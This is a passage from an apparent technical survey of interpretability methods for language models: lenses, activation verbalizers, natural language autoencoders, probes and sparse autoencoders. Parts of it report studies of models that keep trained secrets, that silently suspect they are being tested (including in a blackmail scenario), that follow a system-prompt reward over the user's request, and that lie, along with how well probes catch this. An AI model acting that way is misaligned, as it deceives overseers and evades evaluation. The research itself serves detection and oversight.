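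Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" to get around the restriction. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that stop just before the word would naturally appear. They then averaged the activations at the end of those passages, subtracted the mean over all other words, and corrected for the way activations usually vary. On 126 multi-step questions, the J-lens got much worse as the intermediate concept grew from one token to four, while the template lens stayed roughly constant. But each new word needs a few hundred runs of the model, and someone has to choose the words in advance. Like the tuned lens, the template lens also sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate concept, which makes sense because it too is based on what the model is about to output.

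In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) question whether activations should be compared with the unembedding at all. They studied models that convert image patches into vectors in a language model's residual stream. Their method compares each of these vectors with stored activations from nearly three million image captions and returns the closest matches. Across 15 models, GPT-5 judged 68% of the image vectors interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 24% with the logit lens. Its judgments agreed substantially with those of human annotators. GPT-5 saw only the matched words rather than the full captions, so the improvement did not come from longer descriptions. The logit lens had made many interpretable vectors look meaningless.

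Even a complete list of words would not show how the words relate. A J-lens reading that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show whether the model has linked the number to the legs. Some readings consist of tokens that nobody can interpret. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these come from noise in the average, concepts without a one-token name, or content they fail to recognise.

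## Having a language model describe an activation

Several methods pass an activation to a second language model, the decoder, and have it write a description, because a sentence, unlike a lens's list of tokens, can state how concepts relate. The decoder is usually a copy of the target, the model under study. Its descriptions are easy to read, but a language model can write a plausible sentence whatever vector it receives, so it is hard to tell how much of the description came from the activation.

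### Inserting an activation into another prompt

The simplest method, *Patchscopes* (2024), needs no training. The researcher runs a prompt, copies an activation from a chosen model, layer and token position, and inserts it at a chosen model, layer and position in a second prompt. The model running the second prompt then continues it, and the researcher treats the continuation as a description of the activation. The logit lens is the special case in which the researcher inserts the activation at the last layer and reads only the next token.

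Suppose a researcher copies the vector at the end of "the United States" and substitutes it for the vector at x in the prompt "The currency of x is". If the decoder continues with "the dollar", the vector probably contained enough information to identify the country. It may not have contained the currency, since the decoder can supply that from its own weights once the country is identified.

### Decoders trained to answer questions

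Ordinary language models are not trained to take a mid-layer vector in place of a word, so LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the decoder to interpret such vectors. The researchers gave the target a system prompt (an instruction that sets the assistant's behaviour), for example to talk like a pirate, and collected activations from the conversation. The decoder receives these activations and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and is trained to give the correct answer in free text. The researchers know the correct answer from the system prompt.

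*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) trained decoders on a wider mix of about a million examples. The mix included Pan's questions and yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. It also included a task that needs no human labels, in which the decoder receives the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them.

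An oracle's prompt contains one placeholder token for each activation. After the decoder's second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the placeholder's own residual-stream vector h, rescaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The rescaling lets one decoder accept vectors from different layers, as well as differences between two activations. Training takes only 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B.

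The main tests of the oracle used models trained to keep a secret. In one, versions of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a word such as "moon" without saying it. From activations on prompts that did not mention the word, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On Llama 3.3 70B, which had learned to follow encoded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did worse than a method that used no activations and had the model complete a user message beginning with words like "The secret is".

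Activation oracles often give wrong answers without expressing doubt, because they aren't trained to express it. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared five ways of estimating confidence on the secret-word task. When the auditor could list the possible answers, scoring each candidate directly worked best. For free-text answers, the best estimate was the agreement among twenty sampled answers. This measure is useful, but an oracle that always falls back on the same plausible guess will also give consistent answers.

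### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle answers only the questions that someone thinks to ask, and its question-answering data must come with known answers. Researchers at Anthropic removed both restrictions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target together as a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The verbalizer receives a single activation h in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of four or five short passages. The reconstructor reads the description, without seeing h, and outputs a vector ĥ. The training signal is the distance between the two vectors:

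loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus this loss divided by the loss from always guessing the mean activation. They rescale activations to length 1, and the squared distance between two vectors of that length is 2(1 − cosine similarity). For example, if guessing the mean gives a loss of 0.5, reconstructions with an average cosine similarity of 0.925 give a loss of 0.15 and an FVE of 0.7.

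The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Gradients do not pass through sampled words, so the verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning instead. It samples several descriptions, and training makes those with the smallest reconstruction error more likely.

The loss does not require the text to be readable. In early runs that began from plain copies of the target, some descriptions degenerated into garbled text even as the FVE rose. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize many text snippets by listing the features a language model might use to predict what comes next. They trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. This "warm start" gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8 on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A penalty for moving too far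 from the warm-start distribution keeps the text readable.

NLAs take a lot of compute to run, since they generate about 500 tokens per activation, but they can suggest explanations that nobody thought to ask about. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions of its activations referred to Russian well before the answer began, and before any plausible cue in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. NLAs also helped automated agents audit a model with a planted objective. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA trained on one model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss of FVE.

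### What the decoder can supply by itself

A correct answer may reflect something the target computed. But the decoder may also have recovered the input text from the activation and answered from that, or guessed from the question and its own knowledge. To see how much these alternatives explain, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, gave a model the original text and no activations. The task was to complete facts in six categories, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. These are the average scores:

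| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

Patchscopes came last despite generous scoring, which counted an answer as correct if it appeared after insertion at any layer of the decoder.

Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations. When an ordinary Llama answered from the reconstructed text, it averaged 64% again. High scores on these tasks therefore show only that the activations still contain the prompt.

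A stricter control gives the target model knowledge that the decoder lacks. Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people. The LatentQA decoder named the country of origin 72% of the time when the facts followed stereotypes associated with the people's names, but only 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. On the shuffled version, the decoders' answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned. When the facts were themselves invented, both methods scored zero on all six attributes.

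The reverse test gave the decoder knowledge that the target lacked. Averaged over the six attributes, the LatentQA decoder scored 27% on a target that lacked the facts and 24% on one that had them. Guessing may account for part of both scores, since each attribute had few possible answers, but there is no sign that the target's knowledge helped.

The decoders may have failed because the information was not in the activations. A target model may have learned a person's favourite food without retrieving it each time the name appears. In the version with few possible answers, even a linear probe trained directly on the activations averaged only 25%.

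Activation oracles do somewhat better here. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled dataset, and their open-model oracles named about 14% of the facts, compared with 5% for an untrained decoder. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. A habit of naming common foods or sports should help less when the question offers two options, and the oracles still clearly beat both Patchscopes and decoders trained only on Pan's data in that format. Since the oracles had never seen the biographies, they were probably getting some of the facts from the target's activations. But they missed most of the facts, even though the fine-tuned targets answered over 80% of the questions correctly when asked directly.

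To check a single reading, a researcher can ask the decoder the same question about an activation from an unrelated text, or about a random vector of the same length. If the answer stays the same, it probably came from the question. If the answer changes, the decoder may still have recovered the input text from the activation and answered from that text, a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls the text-inversion confound. The paper recommends giving the decoder activations from several layers and positions, but expects the largest gains to come from a better unsupervised training task.

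In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for information that the target model cannot report from the text. They asked Qwen3-8B for a blogger's age group, the period of a book, and an essayist's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the questions, Qwen was more accurate when it read natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of four to eight activations than when it read the document itself.

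This is better evidence than a high score on country currencies, but it doesn't show that the target model had inferred these attributes. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the clues were in the text, and the verbalizer may have learned to infer the attributes itself. A fairer comparison would be with a similarly trained decoder that receives only the text.

Descriptions seem least useful for explaining why a model did something. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether three activation-based tools, including NLAs, help predict which edits to a prompt would change the target's behaviour. None improved on a predictor that saw only the transcript. The NLA outputs usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour. But when an edit did change the behaviour, they explicitly stated that one caused the other only 0.6% of the time.

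### Why good reconstruction does not make a description true

Suppose a target has two activations, (1, 0) for texts about Paris and (0, 1) for texts about Rome. The verbalizer describes the first as "This text is about London. The model suspects a test." It describes the second the same way, but with "Madrid" instead of "London". If the reconstructor has learned to turn "London" into (1, 0) and "Madrid" into (0, 1), it rebuilds both vectors exactly and the FVE is 1, even though both descriptions name the wrong city. The sentence about a test could also be false without lowering the FVE, because the reconstructor can ignore it.

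Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the general argument that successful reconstruction shows that a description identifies an activation, which a false description can do as well as a true one. The warm start makes the extreme case unlikely, because the reconstructor begins by learning from mostly accurate summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that shuffling, paraphrasing or translating the descriptions into French reduced the FVE only slightly, which is good evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording. But these changes mostly preserve what a description is about, so the test can't detect false content that the verbalizer uses consistently.

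NLAs sometimes make false claims about the input text. The Opus 4.6 NLA claimed that a text about Korean historical records mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source the text never named. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Haiku 4.5 to check claims against the input text, and found that broad themes were right more often than names or quotations. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training, even as reconstruction improved. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too inconsistent to verify a single claim. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers give those more weight.

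Training for better reconstruction can make descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions revealed a plausible method for a maths problem that Qwen had to answer immediately, and whether they identified a book's period. Scores on both tests rose over the first 100 training iterations and then fell, while the reconstruction reward kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions lose details that contribute little to reconstruction and gain details that help it more.

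They also tried rewarding true claims directly. Adding this reward for the last 50 iterations of training substantially improved accuracy, but made the NLA less sensitive to concepts the researchers injected. Applying it throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also trains decoders to invent less, and evaluates earlier methods by checking their answers against the source text. Both approaches should make descriptions of the input more accurate, but they don't directly check claims about what the model was thinking.

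### Claims about plans and beliefs

Interventions provide some evidence on those claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, with "grab it" as the line's last words. The NLA description at the line break mentioned "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the residual stream. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This suggests that the model was using the content the NLA described, though the added vector might simply have promoted the word "mouse".

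A second experiment avoids that problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited only the words about reward in the description, changing "rewarded" to "penalized", and added the resulting vector. This made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. The set-up was fragile, and the original behaviour did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API.

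Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the NLA captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but argue that the same edit would also change a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a particular output.

Šekrst and Geld raise a similar objection to the claim that NLAs detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each Opus 4.6 transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven on which the model never voiced any suspicion. They also flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, or two transcripts, both about designing evaluations. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, but Šekrst and Geld point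 out that the same would happen if the activations encoded only that a prompt looked artificial. The method also misses some cases. In a blackmail scenario, the model openly said it suspected a test in more transcripts than the method flagged.

*Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* concludes that openly released NLAs can "possibly, but definitely not reliably" show a model's silent reasoning about a maths problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they then check by other means. When a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, Opus still reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how internal features affect an output, supported this, indicating that the model drew on both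 numbers but gave more weight to its own.

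## Probes: testing what information the stream contains

A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts one property from an activation, such as whether a sentence is true, and the researcher already knows the correct answers. It is much less able than a decoder that writes descriptions to supply answers from its own knowledge, but it can still reach 97% accuracy by memorising words or by reading information that the model never uses.

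### Building a probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes to separate true from false statements in Meta's Llama 2 models. They filled templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and labelled each statement. They then ran the model on every statement and stored one activation from each run. For the 13-billion-parameter model they took the residual stream at layer 15, at the full stop. Swapping activations between prompts had shown that the end of the sentence affects whether the model calls a statement true. They fitted each probe on a random 80% of the statements and measured its accuracy on the other 20%, and then on entirely different datasets. (A researcher who tries many layers should choose among them on separate data, because some layer will do well by luck.)

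The usual probe is logistic regression:

p(true | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the activation, and training adjusts the direction w and the number b to give the correct labels as much probability as possible. For more than two classes, the probe computes softmax(Ah + b), with one row of A per class. A simpler method takes the difference between the class means and needs no training:

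w = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average activation for true statements and μ₋ the average for false ones.

The two methods find different directions when another feature's direction partly overlaps with the truth direction. Suppose a model represents truth in a two-dimensional stream by adding (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones. It also adds (1, 1) for long sentences and (−1, −1) for short ones, and length is independent of truth.

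| Statement | Activation | Reading along (1, 0) | Reading along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, long | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| True, short | (0, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| False, long | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| False, short | (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 |

The difference of means is (2, 0), which is exactly the direction that represents truth in the stream, but projecting onto it doesn't separate short true statements from long false ones. Logistic regression finds (1, −1), which cancels the effect of length and classifies every statement correctly. However, the difference of means is better for changing a statement's truth value, because adding (2, 0) to "false, short" gives "true, short", while adding a multiple of (1, −1) gives a vector that the model never produces.

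Marks and Tegmark recommend using the difference of means as the feature's direction. For classification, they multiply it by the inverse of Σ, the covariance of the activations within each class. If both classes have the same covariance and data are unlimited, this corrected direction is the one logistic regression finds. In the 13-billion-parameter model, shifting activations along the difference of means for city statements moved the model's true-or-false output on false translations 77% of the way to its output on true ones, compared with 13% for the logistic regression direction. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 58% and 55%.

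Some researchers train probes on sparse autoencoder latents instead of raw activations, but Saurez and colleagues cite evaluations in which these probes did not consistently beat simple linear methods.

### What the probe learns by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model that is not a transformer. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary the same random tag everywhere it appeared. Random tags follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

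| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP gains 0.1 points on the real task and can memorise nearly everything, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence about what ELMo encodes. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Word identity is probably easier to read from the first layer, and it is enough to predict most of the labels.

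Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they are unlike language, because a word such as "love" must always have the same tag and the best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn them. Its prompting method reached 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

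A control works better when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

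Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of effort. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a first small block without any compression. Both of them then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain after every block. The total cost is

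L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | activations)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A label costs one bit if the probe gives it a probability of 50%, and about 0.01 bits at 99%. A probe that finds a simple rule early therefore gives a short code, while one that has to memorise the labels gives a long one.

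On ELMo's word embeddings, a large MLP was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), wrongly suggesting that the random tags were easier to extract. The code length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the parts of speech, correctly indicating that the random tags were harder. Across ten probe settings for this layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but their code length was never shorter. Code length is the more reliable measure of how easily a probe can extract a property, but like accuracy it doesn't show whether the model uses that property.

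### Information the model does not use

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still read tense from one of these networks with 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was the same for a network trained on equally many mixed sentences. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started with random vectors, probe accuracy was only about 63%, again with almost no difference between past-tense and mixed training.

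In a synthetic version, a network had to check whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". The researchers inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect which strings contained it with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors retained less of this irrelevant information.

Recent transformers also keep a lot of information they were not asked about. In the image experiment by Fedzechkina and colleagues, linear probes on the residual stream itself recovered almost every attribute of a scene with near-perfect accuracy, even the colours of background objects. Such details may still be useful to a general-purpose model, which may need them to answer a follow-up question.

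In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the activations and measuring how much BERT's predictions got worse. They trained a linear probe for the property and deleted the probe's direction from the activations. For a probe direction w of length 1, this replaces each activation h with h − (w·h)w. They then trained a new probe on what was left and deleted its direction too, repeating this until no linear probe predicted the property better than always guessing the most common class. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

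A probe on BERT found the ends of phrases with 83% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but deleting this information slightly improved BERT's word predictions. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion. Six is a small sample for a correlation, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can accurately detect.

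The results for properties that did seem important were harder to interpret because INLP deleted so much. For syntactic dependencies, it removed 738 directions, nearly as many as BERT's 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and compared INLP with mean projection, which uses the class means to compute and delete only one direction per class. The intact model predicts 94.1% of words correctly in this set-up, where its input includes the word it has to predict. The table gives the model's accuracy after each deletion.

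| Property deleted | INLP | As many random directions | Mean projection | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

Random deletion did more damage than INLP in two of the three cases, so those two results are not evidence about syntax. Mean projection did far more damage than its random control in all three. BERT seems to use these properties, but much less than the original drops of more than 80 points suggested.

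A third method, LEACE, provably removes all linear information about a property, and gave similar results. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the method, found that deleting part of speech had most of its effect at layer 11, whereas probes detected part of speech best at earlier layers. The layer where a probe works best therefore doesn't reliably show where the model uses the information. Deletion has limits too, since it may also remove correlated properties and can leave non-linear traces of the target property.

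### Probes for truth

Truth probes have attracted the most interest because they might reveal when a model outputs something it represents as false. Their main weakness is that they may detect a property that correlates with truth instead of truth itself. For example, true statements are often more probable as text.

Marks and Tegmark used negated statements to separate truth from probability. "Paris is not in France" is false, but after "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country. For negated translations, truth and text probability correlated at −0.89. Probes trained only to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind, so the model must represent something about truth beyond plausibility. In the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller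 than y") classified Spanish–English translations with over 95% accuracy. But every statement was simple and uncontroversial, so the probes may have detected whether a statement is commonly believed instead of whether it is true.

Later work disagreed about how far this transfer goes. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks had dissimilar directions and failed on one another's tasks, and concluded that models have several incompatible representations of truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested transfer from simple statements to logical variations of them and to question answering. The related work section of *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that such transfer is strong for logical variations and weaker for question answering, and that training on more than 40 varied datasets improves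 it.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues offer a reconciliation in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), based mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes on five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical), and a probe trained on any one transferred well to the others. They also built two harder datasets. In one, the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the instruction and counts as the lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both datasets, barely better than guessing. A probe that tracked literal truth would have scored close to 0 on the second dataset, where the labels are reversed, so these probes apparently tracked neither literal truth nor honesty there.

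A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside more specialised ones, and that probes trained on one domain often miss it. The evidence for a general direction is weaker than it seems, because a probe can combine separate directions. Suppose a model stores truth about geography in one coordinate and truth about arithmetic in another, and each coordinate is 0 for statements from the other domain. The sum of the two coordinates would classify both domains perfectly, even though the model has no shared representation of truth. Ying and colleagues accept that their general direction may be such a combination, which would explain why steering along it slightly worsened a smaller model's preference for correct answers. The transfer among the five kinds of truth is better evidence of a shared representation.

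They also show that the angle between two probes can mislead. Their activations vary mainly along fewer than 100 of the stream's 8,192 dimensions, so two probes can differ in thousands of unimportant dimensions and still classify alike. They therefore weight each dimension by the test data:

similarity(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

where Σ is now the covariance of all the test activations. This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The figure is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is accurate there and the other gives nearly the same scores, the other must be accurate too. The measure is a good reason to distrust claims based on angles alone, but it can't predict how a probe will do on a kind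 of lie that nobody has collected.

Further training can also change which probes work. On the sycophantic answers, factual truth probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the versions trained as chat assistants.

### Probes for deception

A deception probe should detect the intent to mislead, but lies in a dataset often share a format. *Rift* (2026) reports a probe on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that transferred perfectly between lies about geography, science and history. Each subject had only 12 facts, and the lies in all three followed the same template. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

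*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much a probe's score can depend on the format of the data. The two answers in each of its training pairs are identical, and only the system prompt determines whether an answer is deceptive. The best probe scored 0.992 on a new dataset built the same way, but no probe exceeded 0.706 on role-playing scenarios, where the answers themselves differ. When the answers are identical, a probe can do well by detecting traces of the instruction to lie, which would not help find a model that lies without being told to.

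The same paper cites a probe by Apollo, an AI safety organisation, that reached 0.964 on the role-playing scenarios with Llama 3.3 70B. The paper suggests that larger models represent truth more clearly, though comparing two separately developed probes can't establish this. A probe's direction has meaning only in the stream it was fitted to, so researchers can't simply move a probe from one model to another, though the method used to train it might transfer.

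More varied training data helps. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes scoring above 0.96 on clean data became fragile when the text changed. After training on several writing styles, the probes averaged 0.979–0.983 on styles outside the training data, in models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. The apparent tendency for larger models to give worse probes also disappeared. But a new kind of deception is a larger change than a new style, and Ying's sycophancy results suggest that it remains a problem. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes earlier work on strategic deception as strong in several settings but not yet robust, which still seems right.

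### Features that are not single directions

All these probes look for a direction, but some properties may need more than one. Ying and colleagues mention earlier work by Bürger and others that found a two-dimensional truth subspace, which explains why probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. Cyclic properties are another natural case. Suppose a model places the days of the week evenly around a circle, with day k (Monday is 0) at

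(cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7)

A linear classifier with one row per day can identify every day perfectly. If each row is the day's own vector, the correct day scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62. A single direction can't preserve the circular arrangement. Along Monday's direction, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62. A two-class linear probe can separate the weekend from the weekdays because Saturday and Sunday are adjacent on the circle, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest because no straight line divides alternating points on a circle.

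A linear classifier that identified all seven days perfectly would not reveal that they lie on a circle, because it would do equally well if the days had seven unrelated directions. But the circular order is useful for calculation, because moving forward one day is the same rotation, by 2π/7, from every starting day. Adding a fixed vector to the stream could not do this, because the vector from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the vector from Thursday to Friday.

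Transformers trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the days of the week, can learn circles of this kind. In the modular division experiment by Saurez and colleagues, linear probes worked only in the runs that had learned a circle, so a circle doesn't prevent linear probing.

The linear representation hypothesis still holds in a weaker form. A position on the circle is still a weighted sum of two directions, but neither weight corresponds to a property that a person would name. Only the plane as a whole represents the day of the week. The theorem by Saurez and colleagues allows for this, because the fixed subspace it guarantees may have any number of dimensions.

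## Sparse autoencoders: splitting the stream into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, whereas a probe can only look for a property that a researcher has already chosen and labelled. The SAE splits each activation into a small number of learned directions, which researchers then try to interpret. Training an SAE with tens of thousands of directions can take as little as twelve hours on a single GPU, so it is easy to produce a long list of candidate features, but much harder to show that the model itself uses them.

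### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE is a small network that learns to copy activations from one place in a model, such as the residual stream after layer 12. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations. With h for the activation and ĥ for the copy,

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of z is a latent. Its row of W_enc determines which activations switch it on, and its column of W_dec is the direction it adds to the copy. There are many more latents than dimensions. For Google's Gemma 2 2B, whose stream has 2,304 dimensions, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 latents. Training minimises

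loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with the total activity of the latents, and λ sets its weight relative to the first.

The three features from the first section, stored 120 degrees apart in a plane, illustrate this with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the encoder and decoder both use these directions and have no biases. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the encoder's readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the two negative readings to 0, and the decoder returns (1, 0), which matches the input exactly.

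In this example, the L1 penalty is the only part of the loss that favours the true feature directions. Four latents that point left, right, up and down can reconstruct every vector in the plane perfectly, whatever the features are. But when the second feature is active, two of these latents have values of 0.5 and 0.87, giving an L1 penalty of 1.37λ. With a latent along the feature's own direction, the penalty is only λ.

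The penalty can also favour the wrong latents. If the first two features are active together, the stream is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings after ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The right two latents are active, but at half strength, so the SAE's copy of the stream is half as long as it should be. Raising both latents to 1 would correct the copy, with a penalty of 2λ. A single extra latent along (0.5, 0.87) would also correct it, with a penalty of only λ. When two features often occur together, training may therefore produce one latent for the combination instead of one for each feature.

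### TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka

In a real stream, false readings are often positive, so ReLU alone doesn't remove them. Suppose an active feature has a reading of 1 and an absent one has a reading of 0.2. A bias of −0.2 brings the absent feature's reading to 0, but it also lowers the active feature's reading to 0.8. The L1 penalty similarly shrinks true readings.

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest readings at each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no L1 penalty. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, which lets some tokens use more latents than others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent. With a threshold of 0.3, the false reading of 0.2 becomes 0 and the true reading stays at 1.

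Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested dolls, change the loss instead. The first few hundred latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first few thousand, and so on up to the full set. This pushes general features into the early latents, which must reconstruct the activation without the later, more specialised ones.

JumpReLU SAEs are usually trained with a penalty on the average number of active latents, called L0. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that this average ignores how activity is distributed across latents. One latent that is active on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as fifty that are active on 1% each. Both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs learn some very frequent latents, many of which seem uninterpretable. Adding a penalty on squared frequency removed most of them from JumpReLU SAEs but made the reconstructions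 slightly less accurate. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) disputes that such latents are a defect, arguing that many represent real properties that are nearly always present, such as a token's position in the text.

### Labelling the latents

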